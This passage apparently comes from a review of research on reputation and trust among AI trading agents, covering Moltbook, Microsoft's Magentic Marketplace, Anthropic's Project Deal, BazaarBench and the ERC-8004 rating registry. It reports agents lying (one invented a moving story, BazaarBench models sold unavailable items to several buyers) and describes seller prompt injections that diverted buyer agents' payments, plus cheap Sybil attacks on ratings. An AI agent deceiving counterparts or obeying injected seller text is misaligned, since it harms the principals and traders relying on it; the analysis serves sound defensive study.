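Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoltNet* that agents responded strongly to upvotes. For each of about 45,000 agents, they calculated what share of the agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was around 60% for agents with the most karma but only about 35% for agents with little karma, which posted more before their most upvoted post than after it. The test had no comparison group to account for the many other reasons that posting rises and falls.

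Feng and colleagues also report that 71% of the agents they examined wrote posts less like their profile descriptions after their most popular post. Upvotes may not have caused this change. More than half of all posts in their data contained code for creating a token called mbc-20, and on 9 February the share reached 96%. An agent that began posting this code would have moved away from its description whether or not anyone had upvoted it.

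Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ran a better test of whether votes shaped content. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and checked whether each group more closely resembled the higher-scoring or lower-scoring posts in the previous group. Then they shuffled the scores and repeated the calculation. The results were almost the same with real and shuffled scores, so agents do not seem to have learned from votes what to write. Upvotes could still have affected how often agents posted, which this test did not measure.

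The token craze also drew complaints from other agents. Token posts spread into 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Across the 160 communities, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the craze, 305 of which complained about it. They call this enforcement of norms, but they did not show that the complaints stopped anyone. Agents on Moltbook could ignore complaints without losing anything, whereas an agent criticised in the donation game could lose its next 5 points.

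Instructions had a much clearer effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with what agents did after each change. Content filters and limits on posting worked immediately. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic until Moltbook made it a step in their checklist. Similarly, a falling score affected the merchants in Yang and colleagues' simulation only when their software drew attention to it. A designer who wants agents to respect reputation should probably make checking it a step in the agent's procedure rather than rely on the agent to notice it.

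### Why a link with followers does not make karma a measure of trust

In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) collected 3,050 posts and found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and number of followers. They conclude that karma is a robust indicator of trust among agents. But that correlation, if accurate, means that karma statistically explains only about 18% of the variance in follower numbers.

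An agent can also follow another without relying on it for a task. It gives up nothing by following, and might do so because the account is amusing or appears at the top of the feed. A place at the top of the feed would bring an account both upvotes and followers, producing the correlation without any trust. Followers may also see an account's posts more often and so upvote them more, in which case the followers would be causing the karma.

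The correlation may not hold across the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected more than 100,000 agent profiles, found almost no correlation between karma and followers (r = 0.001). A few accounts with enormous karma can distort such correlations, so we can't infer much about a typical agent from either figure. A useful study would test whether agents with high karma keep their promises more often, or whether others give them riskier work, but none of these Moltbook studies tested either.

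### People behind the agents

Some Moltbook accounts were not acting on their own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes two discoveries from the site's first days. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook's database was unsecured and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system let people post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials.

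Li used the time between posts to try to separate independent agents from those that people were steering. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person's prompts come at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, so an agent that posts every four hours, give or take one hour, would score about 0.25. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as signs of independence and human influence, respectively. The rest were unclear.

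These percentages are only rough, because software can be irregular too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found uneven timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, but many of those agents acted in bursts far too fast for a person. An agent can also post on a regular schedule while following its owner's script. Li's evidence on coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the data, often posting within a second of each other, until Moltbook intervened.

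Moltbook's statistics therefore don't reliably show how AI agents behave when left alone. If accounts ignored upvotes, the agents may have been indifferent to them, or their owners may have been using the accounts to advertise something. The complaints aren't firm evidence that agents enforce norms either, since a person could have written or prompted any of them.

The case against karma as a measure of trust holds regardless of who was posting. One owner with hundreds of agents could cast hundreds of votes. Anyone who could post as another agent could also damage its record or exploit its good name, so even an honest history might not belong to the agent now using it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that some agents had published their own access keys in posts, so repairing the database did not entirely remove this risk.

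Ting and colleagues note that Meta later acquired Moltbook. The large studies cover its first weeks and end by 9 March 2026. By then, 92.7% of the agents that had acted at least five times had been silent for more than two days.

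## Two test markets run by agents: Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal

Agents on Moltbook could ignore karma without losing anything because it had no buying power, but an agent that picks the wrong seller in a market wastes its principal's money. In two experiments in late 2025, agents bought and sold for many principals at once. Microsoft simulated a market of restaurants and building contractors, while Anthropic let agents trade its employees' real belongings. Microsoft's market had no ratings, and Anthropic doesn't describe any in its market. Both experiments still help in judging reputation systems, because ratings work only if buyers take them into account and people can tell good service from bad.

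### How the simulated market worked

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave every customer and every business its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A typical customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

A customer's agent first searched for businesses and received their names and descriptions. It then sent them text messages to ask about menus, prices and amenities. A business's agent could reply and send an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices, but it could not contact a customer first. The customer's agent accepted a proposal by sending a simulated payment. Both kinds of agent could also collect new messages.

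The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = V × F − P

P is the price the customer pays. F is 1 if the order meets the whole request and 0 if anything is missing. V is what a complete match is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the requested items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with everything gains $12. One who pays $9 at a restaurant without live music loses $9, although a real diner would presumably get something out of the meal. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

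With ordinary keyword search, the commercial models generally did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best matches, several models came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents could ask sensible questions and choose well when they had few bad options.

### More choice, worse purchases

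A longer list of search results ought to help a shopper that never gets tired. Bansal and colleagues increased the number of results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell with every model they tested. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt it.)

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100, but its welfare score fell from 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text an agent works from. Those businesses also send offers, and the agent may accept one before a better offer arrives.

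A marketplace could use reputation to shorten the list of businesses before an agent sees it. That would only partly help here, because the agents' main difficulty was finding a business that fitted the request. For example, a restaurant with an excellent record might not have the outdoor seating a customer asked for.

### The first offer usually wins

Bansal and colleagues also recorded whether agents chose the first, second or third proposal. GPT-4o took the first every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in 93.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that anyone can download, in 80%. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller in some conditions. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

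These rates are all multiples of 1/15, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases. The direction of the effect is clear, but its exact size is not. In a companion test of search order, the businesses were identical. If they were identical here as well, the customers lost nothing by taking the first offer, but it is still worrying that the agents didn't wait to see whether other offers were better.

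A buyer that takes the first offer does not reward a good record. Suppose a seller that usually answers first makes $5 on an honest order and $6 if it skimps. If buyers' agents accept the first offer 90% of the time without checking records, the seller would lose at most 10% of its orders by ruining its reputation. Out of 1,000 orders, it would keep at least 900 and earn at least $5,400 by skimping, compared with $5,000 by being honest. If agents compared records half the time, skimping could bring in as little as $3,000. This seller also has more reason to spend money on faster software than on better work.

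A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, but it would also need to shuffle them for each buyer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a later study of AI shoppers, found a strong bias toward whichever option came first in the list. Even with shuffling, some sales would depend on which offer happened to be listed first.

Bansal and colleagues measured all these first-offer rates in 2025. Later studies tested newer models, but in different settings. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, had a buyer's agent bargain with a single seller for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of these tasks, meaning it neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually bargained diligently but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks. Haste therefore seems to be less of a problem than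 it was, but the benchmark had only one seller, so it did not test whether the newer models would compare several.

Training may also help. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that faced three buyers with almost identical opening bids. Before training, the agent fixed on the buyer who had opened slightly higher, at $10.50, and captured 1.5% of the available gain. After training, it held out for more and captured 84.7%. This is one illustrative example, and it concerns a seller, but it suggests that developers can train agents not to settle too early.

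### Fake awards and invented customers

Bansal and colleagues then let one business put manipulative text in its description. They compared six conditions, including an honest description. Two of the others resembled ordinary false advertising. In one, the business claimed credentials such as a place in the Michelin Guide, and in the other it used invented reviews and 50,000 satisfied customers as "social proof". A third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.

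The last two were prompt injections, in which a seller writes text that looks like an instruction from the system, hoping the buyer's agent will obey it. In the basic version, the seller told agents to always choose its restaurant. In the strong version, the seller declared an emergency and said the health department had closed one competitor and the FBI was investigating others.

| Customer's model | Fake credentials and social proof | Prompt injection |
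|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to the manipulator | Often diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clear increase in payments to the manipulator | Often diverted all payments |

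A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases for a useful comparison.

Fake credentials and invented customers work as a false reputation, giving a buyer the same kind of information as a real record. The food-poisoning warning and the strong injection give competitors a false bad record. The customers' agents had nowhere to check these claims, so they could only decide whether to believe the seller.

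The resistance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging but hard to interpret. The experiment did not include a restaurant with a genuine award, so we can't tell whether the model recognised the false claims or ignored credentials altogether. An agent that ignores all credentials is safe from fake ones, but it gives honest sellers no reason to earn real ones. For a reputation system to work, agents have to discount what sellers write about themselves and still act on records from other sources.

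A seller that can guess which model a customer uses could also tailor its wording to that model. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measured how much more a seller could charge if its listing contained a particular marketing cue. The AI shoppers responded to some cues and not others, and the pattern was only partly the same from model to model.

The restaurants in Magentic Marketplace did not prepare any food, and one purchase had no effect on the next. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns that simulated markets can produce precise-looking figures for prices and welfare even when the sellers do not respond to incentives as real sellers would. In its case study, giving sellers a stronger incentive to make money did not consistently raise their profits. Magentic Marketplace is better evidence of how particular models choose than of how much money real customers would gain or lose.

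### A week of trading at Anthropic

Project Deal had fewer agents than Magentic Marketplace, but they traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered to let AI agents buy and sell for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. These answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had $100 to spend.

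The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked agents at random, and each one picked could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Their owners could not step in or approve anything. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had. Another, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home.

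Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not learn which until they had answered a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants then met to hand over the goods.

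### What a stronger agent was worth

Because the same item could sell in several of the markets, Anthropic could compare the prices different agents got for it. In the mixed markets, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The table gives the average differences.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus 4.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
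| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two models were equally good. The p-values for the price differences are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the estimates are imprecise. By a rough calculation from the p-values, the true advantage could be from about 25 cents to $5 for sellers and from 50 cents to $4.40 for buyers. Anthropic also notes that the figures may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, because the agents determined which sales took place.

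The average item sold for $20.05, so the central estimates are about an eighth of the price. The two effects can also combine. Items that Opus agents sold to Haiku agents averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though these averages cover different mixes of goods.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help the way using a better model did. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less either.

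### Losing without noticing

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. The two ends of the scale stood for unfairness to opposite sides, so complaints from buyers and sellers could have cancelled out. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

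Anthropic also asked people to rank their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. With only 28 people, the survey could have missed a modest preference. But these participants could see all four sets of results, while an ordinary principal sees only one.

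Principals cannot rate an agent accurately if they cannot tell that it bargained badly. If Haiku had sold the bike in the real market, the seller would have seen a quick sale for $38 and might have given the agent five stars. The buyer's rating would be even more misleading, since someone who gets a $65 bike for $38 has good reason to praise the agent that sold it. An agent could therefore earn an excellent reputation with both sides by selling its principal's goods for too little.

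Tests can measure bargaining better than customers can, because the tester knows both sides' limits. In SocialReasoning-Bench, a buyer's agent scores 1 if it gets the lowest price the seller would accept and 0 if it pays the most its principal would. If the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a price of $95 saves the buyer $5 of a possible $40, for a score of 0.125. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, so a rating based on completed purchases would have made the four models tested look nearly perfect, but each model's average score was at or near zero.

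Microsoft scores the agent's conduct separately, by comparing each step with what a competent negotiator would have done. An agent that accepts the first offer may get a good price because the seller was generous, and the conduct score shows that it was lucky. A marketplace could publish both scores next to customers' ratings, but the scores would describe only the tested version of the agent.

Stronger agents could also widen inequality. Tomašev and colleagues worried that small advantages in bargaining would add up over thousands of deals. Project Deal suggests that people with weaker agents may not complain or switch to a better one, because they don't know they are losing out.

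### When agents have more to gain by cheating

Project Deal provides much less evidence about dishonesty. The participants were self-selected colleagues who presumably trusted one another already, half of the items sold for $12 or less, and the owners exchanged them face to face. One participant told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". People's reputations at work probably did much of what a rating system would do among strangers. Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

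A later simulation, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), gave agents more opportunity to cheat. It had three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents that traded for 30 simulated days, rated each other and could look up each other's profiles. The researchers then copied each market and put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Most of these models were newer than those in Magentic Marketplace. The 20 agents had ordinary instructions to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models promised the same item to more than one buyer.

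Under those instructions, 15.4% of the deals the tested sellers agreed to went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. The share rose to 33.4% when the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%. These simulation results do not estimate how common fraud would be on a real site.

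Fake reputation claims were less successful here than in the restaurant market. During the first 30 days, 282 messages or other texts with unsupported claims about a trader's reputation reached other agents. An AI judge found no case in which the recipient relied on one. The profiles may have helped, since an agent could check a claim of 200 five-star reviews against them, but the models were also newer. The judge may also have missed some cases, because a claim can influence an agent that never mentions it.

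Bad deals were much harder for the agents to spot. When a buyer inspected an item, the software usually returned a quality figure that matched the seller's description, whatever the item's real condition. The platform recorded a deal as complete once both sides confirmed it, and 83% of deals were completed under the hostile instructions, against 86% under the ordinary ones. A reputation score that counted completed deals would hardly have differed between the two sets of instructions. Wang and colleagues could identify the bad deals only because their simulator kept a separate record of each item's owner and condition. A real marketplace would have to piece that information together from independent inspections, delivery records and complaints.

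## ERC-8004: a public reputation registry for agents and what was found in it

Marketplaces usually keep their records of sellers private, so an agent's reputation on one marketplace doesn't carry over to the next. ERC-8004 (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comment) is a standard for a public record that no marketplace owns. Any agent can read the record, and almost anyone can add to it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025, and the record opened for use on 29 January 2026. According to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, people from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard.

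### Three registries

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger with identical copies on many computers. Anyone can add an entry by paying a fee, and nobody can delete one. Each entry comes from an address, which works like an account number and belongs to whoever holds its secret key. An address costs nothing to create and has no name attached.

ERC-8004 consists of three programs on the blockchain, each keeping one kind of record. Long texts are expensive to store there, so the programs hold short entries and link to files kept elsewhere.

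| Registry | On the blockchain | In outside files |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner's address, its payment address and a link to its registration file | The agent's name, description and services, and how to reach them |
| Reputation | A number, up to two labels saying what it measures, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | Optional details of the job, including proof of payment |
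| Validation | Who checked a piece of work, and the result | The work itself and the evidence from the check |

The validation registry is meant for work that customers cannot easily judge. The standard calls for stronger checks as the stakes rise, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. A validator might put down a deposit, repeat the job, and lose the deposit if its report is false. It might also rely on secure hardware that certifies which program ran, or on a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output.

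### From registration to a rating

Suppose the data seller in the shopkeeper's story used ERC-8004. Its owner would pay the fee to register the agent and receive a number for it, say 4217. The owner would then link that number to a file that describes the agent's sales tables and gives its A2A address. The research agent would find the file through the identity registry, look up the seller's past ratings in the reputation registry and decide whether to buy.

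ERC-8004 does not handle payments. The research agent could pay through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for something on the web when requesting it. If the figures turned out to be false, the research agent could give agent 4217 a rating of 5 under the label "quality" and attach a file with the payment's reference number. The seller could publish a reply but could not remove the rating. The research agent could withdraw the rating, but the registry would still show it, marked as withdrawn.

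Merlini Ferrão (2026) warns in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread that an instruction hidden in text on a blockchain can mislead every agent that ever reads it, because nobody can take the text down. A reviewer could hide such an instruction in the reputation registry's labels, which are free text. Merlini Ferrão proposes that agents' software remove suspicious phrases and mark the remaining text as coming from outside, but concedes that new wording may get past this filter.

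The rules for reviewers became looser before launch. The first draft required an agent that accepted a task to authorise the customer to rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live has neither restriction. Any address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators can rate an agent, and the rating can be any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

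Under the old requirement, a dishonest agent could authorise invented customers and refuse real ones. But the requirement would have kept strangers from planting bad ratings, and the 0–100 limit would have prevented the cheapest attack on an agent's average rating.

### Registrations without agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of ERC-8004 across several blockchains. It covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and on two cheaper networks that run the same programs, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch to 13 May 2026. By then the three chains had 173,473 registrations, more than half of them on BNB Smart Chain.

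Few of these were agents that anyone could hire. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% had a valid file, but most of those files came from templates. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on that chain.

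A listed service may not work either. ASPERN, a company that sells data on the agent economy, reported in October 2026 that only 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted responded.

Some empty registrations have innocent explanations. An owner may want to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a very poor guide to the number of working agents. ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations in October, and only 22% had a file it could read.

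### Four conditions for a usable score

The quickest way for an agent to use the registry is to look up the average of another agent's ratings. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for that average to be a usable sign of trust, and the registry met none of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few false ratings must not move the average far. Each rating must reflect a real transaction, and faking a score must cost more than the fake could earn.

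The scales differ because developers can use the rating field for whatever they like. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, which advises developers on the labels, stores both a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 as 560. It converts stars to a scale of 100, so two stars become 40. An agent with those three entries would have a meaningless average of 387, which a slower response would raise.

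The registry can restrict an average to entries with a given label, but people use the same label in different ways. On Ethereum, 19 ratings carried the label "review". Their median was 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were apparently rating out of 5 and others out of 100. Ratings labeled "reachable" should be 1 for yes or 0 for no, yet at least one agent received a 65.

### Moving an average with one rating

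Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants to change the mean to t. The existing ratings add up to nm. After one more rating, the total must be (n + 1)t, so the false rating has to be

(n + 1)t − nm

A single false rating can make an agent with nine poor reviews look excellent. If the nine ratings have a mean of 20 and the attacker wants a mean of 95, the false rating must be 10 × 95 − 9 × 20 = 770. This raises the total from 180 to 950, and 950 divided by 10 is 95.

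The same method can ruin a good agent's score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that mean down to zero. A long record offers no real protection, because the attacker can submit a more extreme rating. Xiong and colleagues calculate that an agent would need around 10³⁷ honest ratings before the registry's limit on rating size stopped a single rating from moving the mean by 10 points.

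A cap on ratings prevents this attack, since nobody could submit 770 on a scale that ends at 100. The attacker would have to submit many top ratings instead. If the cap is c, the number needed is

n(t − m) / (c − t)

rounded up. In the example, that is 9 × 75 / 5 = 135 ratings of 100. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so the whole attack would cost about 36 cents.

A median also ignores a single extreme rating because it depends on the middle of the list, but an attacker who outnumbers the honest reviewers can set it. If all nine honest ratings were 20, ten false ratings of 100 would make the median 100, at a cost of less than 3 cents. The median is cheaper to attack than the capped average in this case, though it is much harder to shift with only one or two false ratings. Neither method limits how many fake reviewers one person can create.

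Most agents had too few ratings for either method to offer much protection. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues looked at labels that seemed to use a 100-point scale and assumed a cap of 100. The median agent on each chain needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

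The median fee was $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. To estimate what an attacker might gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments on Base that they could trace to a single agent. The median agent with any such payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false rating. An agent's past income is only a rough guide to what a fake score could earn, but the gap is so wide that a better estimate would probably not change the conclusion. Most of these agents had also handled very little money.

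### Reviewers with the same funder

A new address cannot submit a rating until someone sends it currency to pay the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the first address that funded it, then to the first address that funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers as Sybils when these trails led back to the same source, whether on one chain or across several. The table shows their results, including how many rated agents had ratings only from flagged reviewers.

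| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of funds does not prove that one person controls the addresses. Strangers who withdraw their first funds from the same exchange can share a funder, and so can honest customers whose platform pays their fees. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain.

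The reviewers' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded from one address wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that chain, and 73% of their ratings were a score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses that each rated ten agents 100, and 79 of those addresses did nothing afterwards. The shared-funder test would probably have missed those 80, because their money came through a program on the blockchain and the test doesn't count such programs as funders. The test can therefore undercount Sybils as well as overcount them.

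Some of the false ratings seem to have been meant to promote the agents that customers were most likely to hire. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a listed service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Where an agent in the first group had both flagged and other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered its average by a median of 15.9 points.

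On Base, by contrast, flagged reviewers rated nearly everything, including thousands of registrations with no file. That looks more like automated activity than an attempt to win customers for particular agents. On BNB Smart Chain, among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had lowered the typical agent's average, perhaps because so many of the flagged ratings were 70.

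Comparing ratings across chains also casts doubt on the scores, and this evidence doesn't depend on the flags. A good agent should do well on every chain where it is rated, but for the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two average scores had almost no correlation (0.05). Different labels and scales could account for some of this, though they would also make the scores hard to use.

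### Ratings tied to a payment

Ratings would be more convincing if reviewers had to show that they had bought something. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment but doesn't require or check it. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a specific task.

Some reviewers might have paid without attaching the proof, so Xiong and colleagues searched Base for their payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Some of the others may have paid in a different way or tried a free service, but a buyer can't tell from the registry which reviewers had actually used the agent.

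Proof of payment did not separate honest reviewers from suspicious ones either. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the 770 ratings that included it, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues point out that a reviewer can type anything into the proof-of-payment field.

But many of these proofs pointed to real payments. Of the ratings on Base, 669 included a code that identifies an x402 payment, and 668 of those codes led to real transfers into one escrow program, part of Virtuals Protocol's system for hiring agents. Linked addresses may have been buying from agents that their own operator controlled, or the shared-funder test may have flagged genuine customers. The transfers alone do not show which explanation is right, because the escrow program pools everyone's money and a deposit does not show which agent it was for.

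Requiring a real payment would still make false ratings more expensive. Suppose an escrow service keeps 5% of each payment, and an attacker uses a fake customer to buy a $10 job from their own agent. The attacker gets $9.50 back, so each rating costs 50 cents plus fees. The 135 ratings in the earlier example would then cost about $68 instead of 36 cents. If the customer could pay the agent directly, the attacker would lose only the fees. Ratings for one-cent jobs would also cost almost nothing, unless larger payments gave a rating more weight.

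The rule could also put honest agents' records under the wrong name. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread describes companies whose agents pay through a regulated custodian, a firm that holds money for them. The custodian's key signs the payment and the feedback, so the agent's history is recorded under the custodian's name. If the company changes custodians, that history stays under the old custodian's name. The developer suggests linking the custodian's key to the agent with a signed certificate, which the standard does not yet support.

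### The designers' reply

The drafts describe the registry as a public collection of ratings in a common format and leave the scoring to other services. The designers never intended the plain average to serve as a trust score. In the later draft on Ethereum's site, they acknowledge that Sybil attacks are possible and say they expect "many players to build reputation systems", for instance by rating the reviewers.

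Counting only trusted reviewers is a good defense against the attack with a single rating of 770, because the buyer would never include that rating. The live registry requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers before it calculates an average. But another function returns the address of everyone who has rated an agent, so carelessly written software can copy that whole list into the request and get the unfiltered average.

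Filtering by reviewer also requires knowing which reviewers are honest, and the services that were supposed to rate reviewers did not exist when Xiong and colleagues studied the registry. A service that chose the trusted reviewers would have similar power to whoever picks EigenTrust's trusted peers. Filtering by label does not help when people use the same label for several scales.

The larger problem is that there may be few honest ratings to work with. If the flags are roughly right, a perfect filter on Base would leave 87% of rated agents with no ratings, and no formula can make up for ratings that honest customers never gave. ASPERN's October figures suggest that honest ratings were still scarce. Ten addresses had written 42% of the 735,701 agent ratings it had read, and 81% of rated agents had exactly one reviewer. ASPERN does not say which registries these ratings came from. When an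 agent has only one rating, the median and the average both equal that rating.

Outsiders could investigate these reviewers only because the ratings and the flow of money were public, which supports the designers' case for openness. A private marketplace could hide the same problem from everyone but its own staff. Public data makes the registry easier to audit, but the ratings are not yet safe to use.

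### What Xiong and colleagues would change

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the designers, revised the paper in response to their comments, and recommended six changes.

| Problem | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Registrations with no working agent | One standard test of whether an agent is live, with inactive ones hidden from searches |
| Mixed scales | A public list that fixes each label's unit and range and says whether higher is better, plus one label for an overall rating |
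| Averages that one rating can move | A median or trimmed average, with limits on each rating and each reviewer's influence |
| No evidence of a transaction | A link to a verified payment or task, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without one |
| Ratings that cost almost nothing | A deposit that dishonest reviewers lose, or more weight for reviewers who have paid more |
| One party with many addresses | A limit on the combined influence of addresses with the same funder or verified owner |

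The changes to scales and averages are the easiest to make, and they would fix real mistakes. A limit on each reviewer's influence is also overdue, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. But even with that limit, an attacker with enough addresses could still outvote honest customers. Preventing this depends on the last three changes in the table, and each has a drawback. For example, proof of payment excludes people who used a free service, and deposits discourage honest reviewers who have nothing to gain from leaving a rating.

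A limit per funder would treat customers of the same exchange as one person, and an attacker could avoid it by using several funders. Verified owners would be harder to fake, but somebody would have to verify them, and the registry's open design was meant to avoid that.

### What developers have adopted

Several projects have made some of these changes for their own users. Xiong and colleagues mention Nuwa's version of the registry, which limits ratings to between 0 and 100, and QuantuLabs' software, which stores revenue in a consistent format. Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. An agent that reads the main registry directly gets none of these protections.

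Some developers have started to connect ratings to payments. In the discussion thread, the developers of Assay Protocol say their escrow program on Base sends a rating to the registry after every successful payment. This prevents a customer from rating a job that never took place. But the program sends ratings only after successes, and each rating is Assay's own score for the agent, so buyers must trust how Assay calculates it. Assay had indexed 59 agents at the time of the post.

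In *ERC-8183*, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose a more general arrangement. A customer puts money in escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator named for the job decides whether the work is complete. ERC-8004 could then record the decision. Crapis also helped write ERC-8004, and the ERC-8183 draft dates from February 2026, before the study. This arrangement would give ratings a firmer basis, but the evaluator, like the AI judge in Google DeepMind's plan, has to be honest and able to recognise bad work.

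None of the six changes appears to have been made to ERC-8004. *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ethereum's standards site gained two more drafts for agents in October. One covers group decisions and the other covers how agents point to their skills, tasks and identities, so neither deals with false ratings.

### The validation registry

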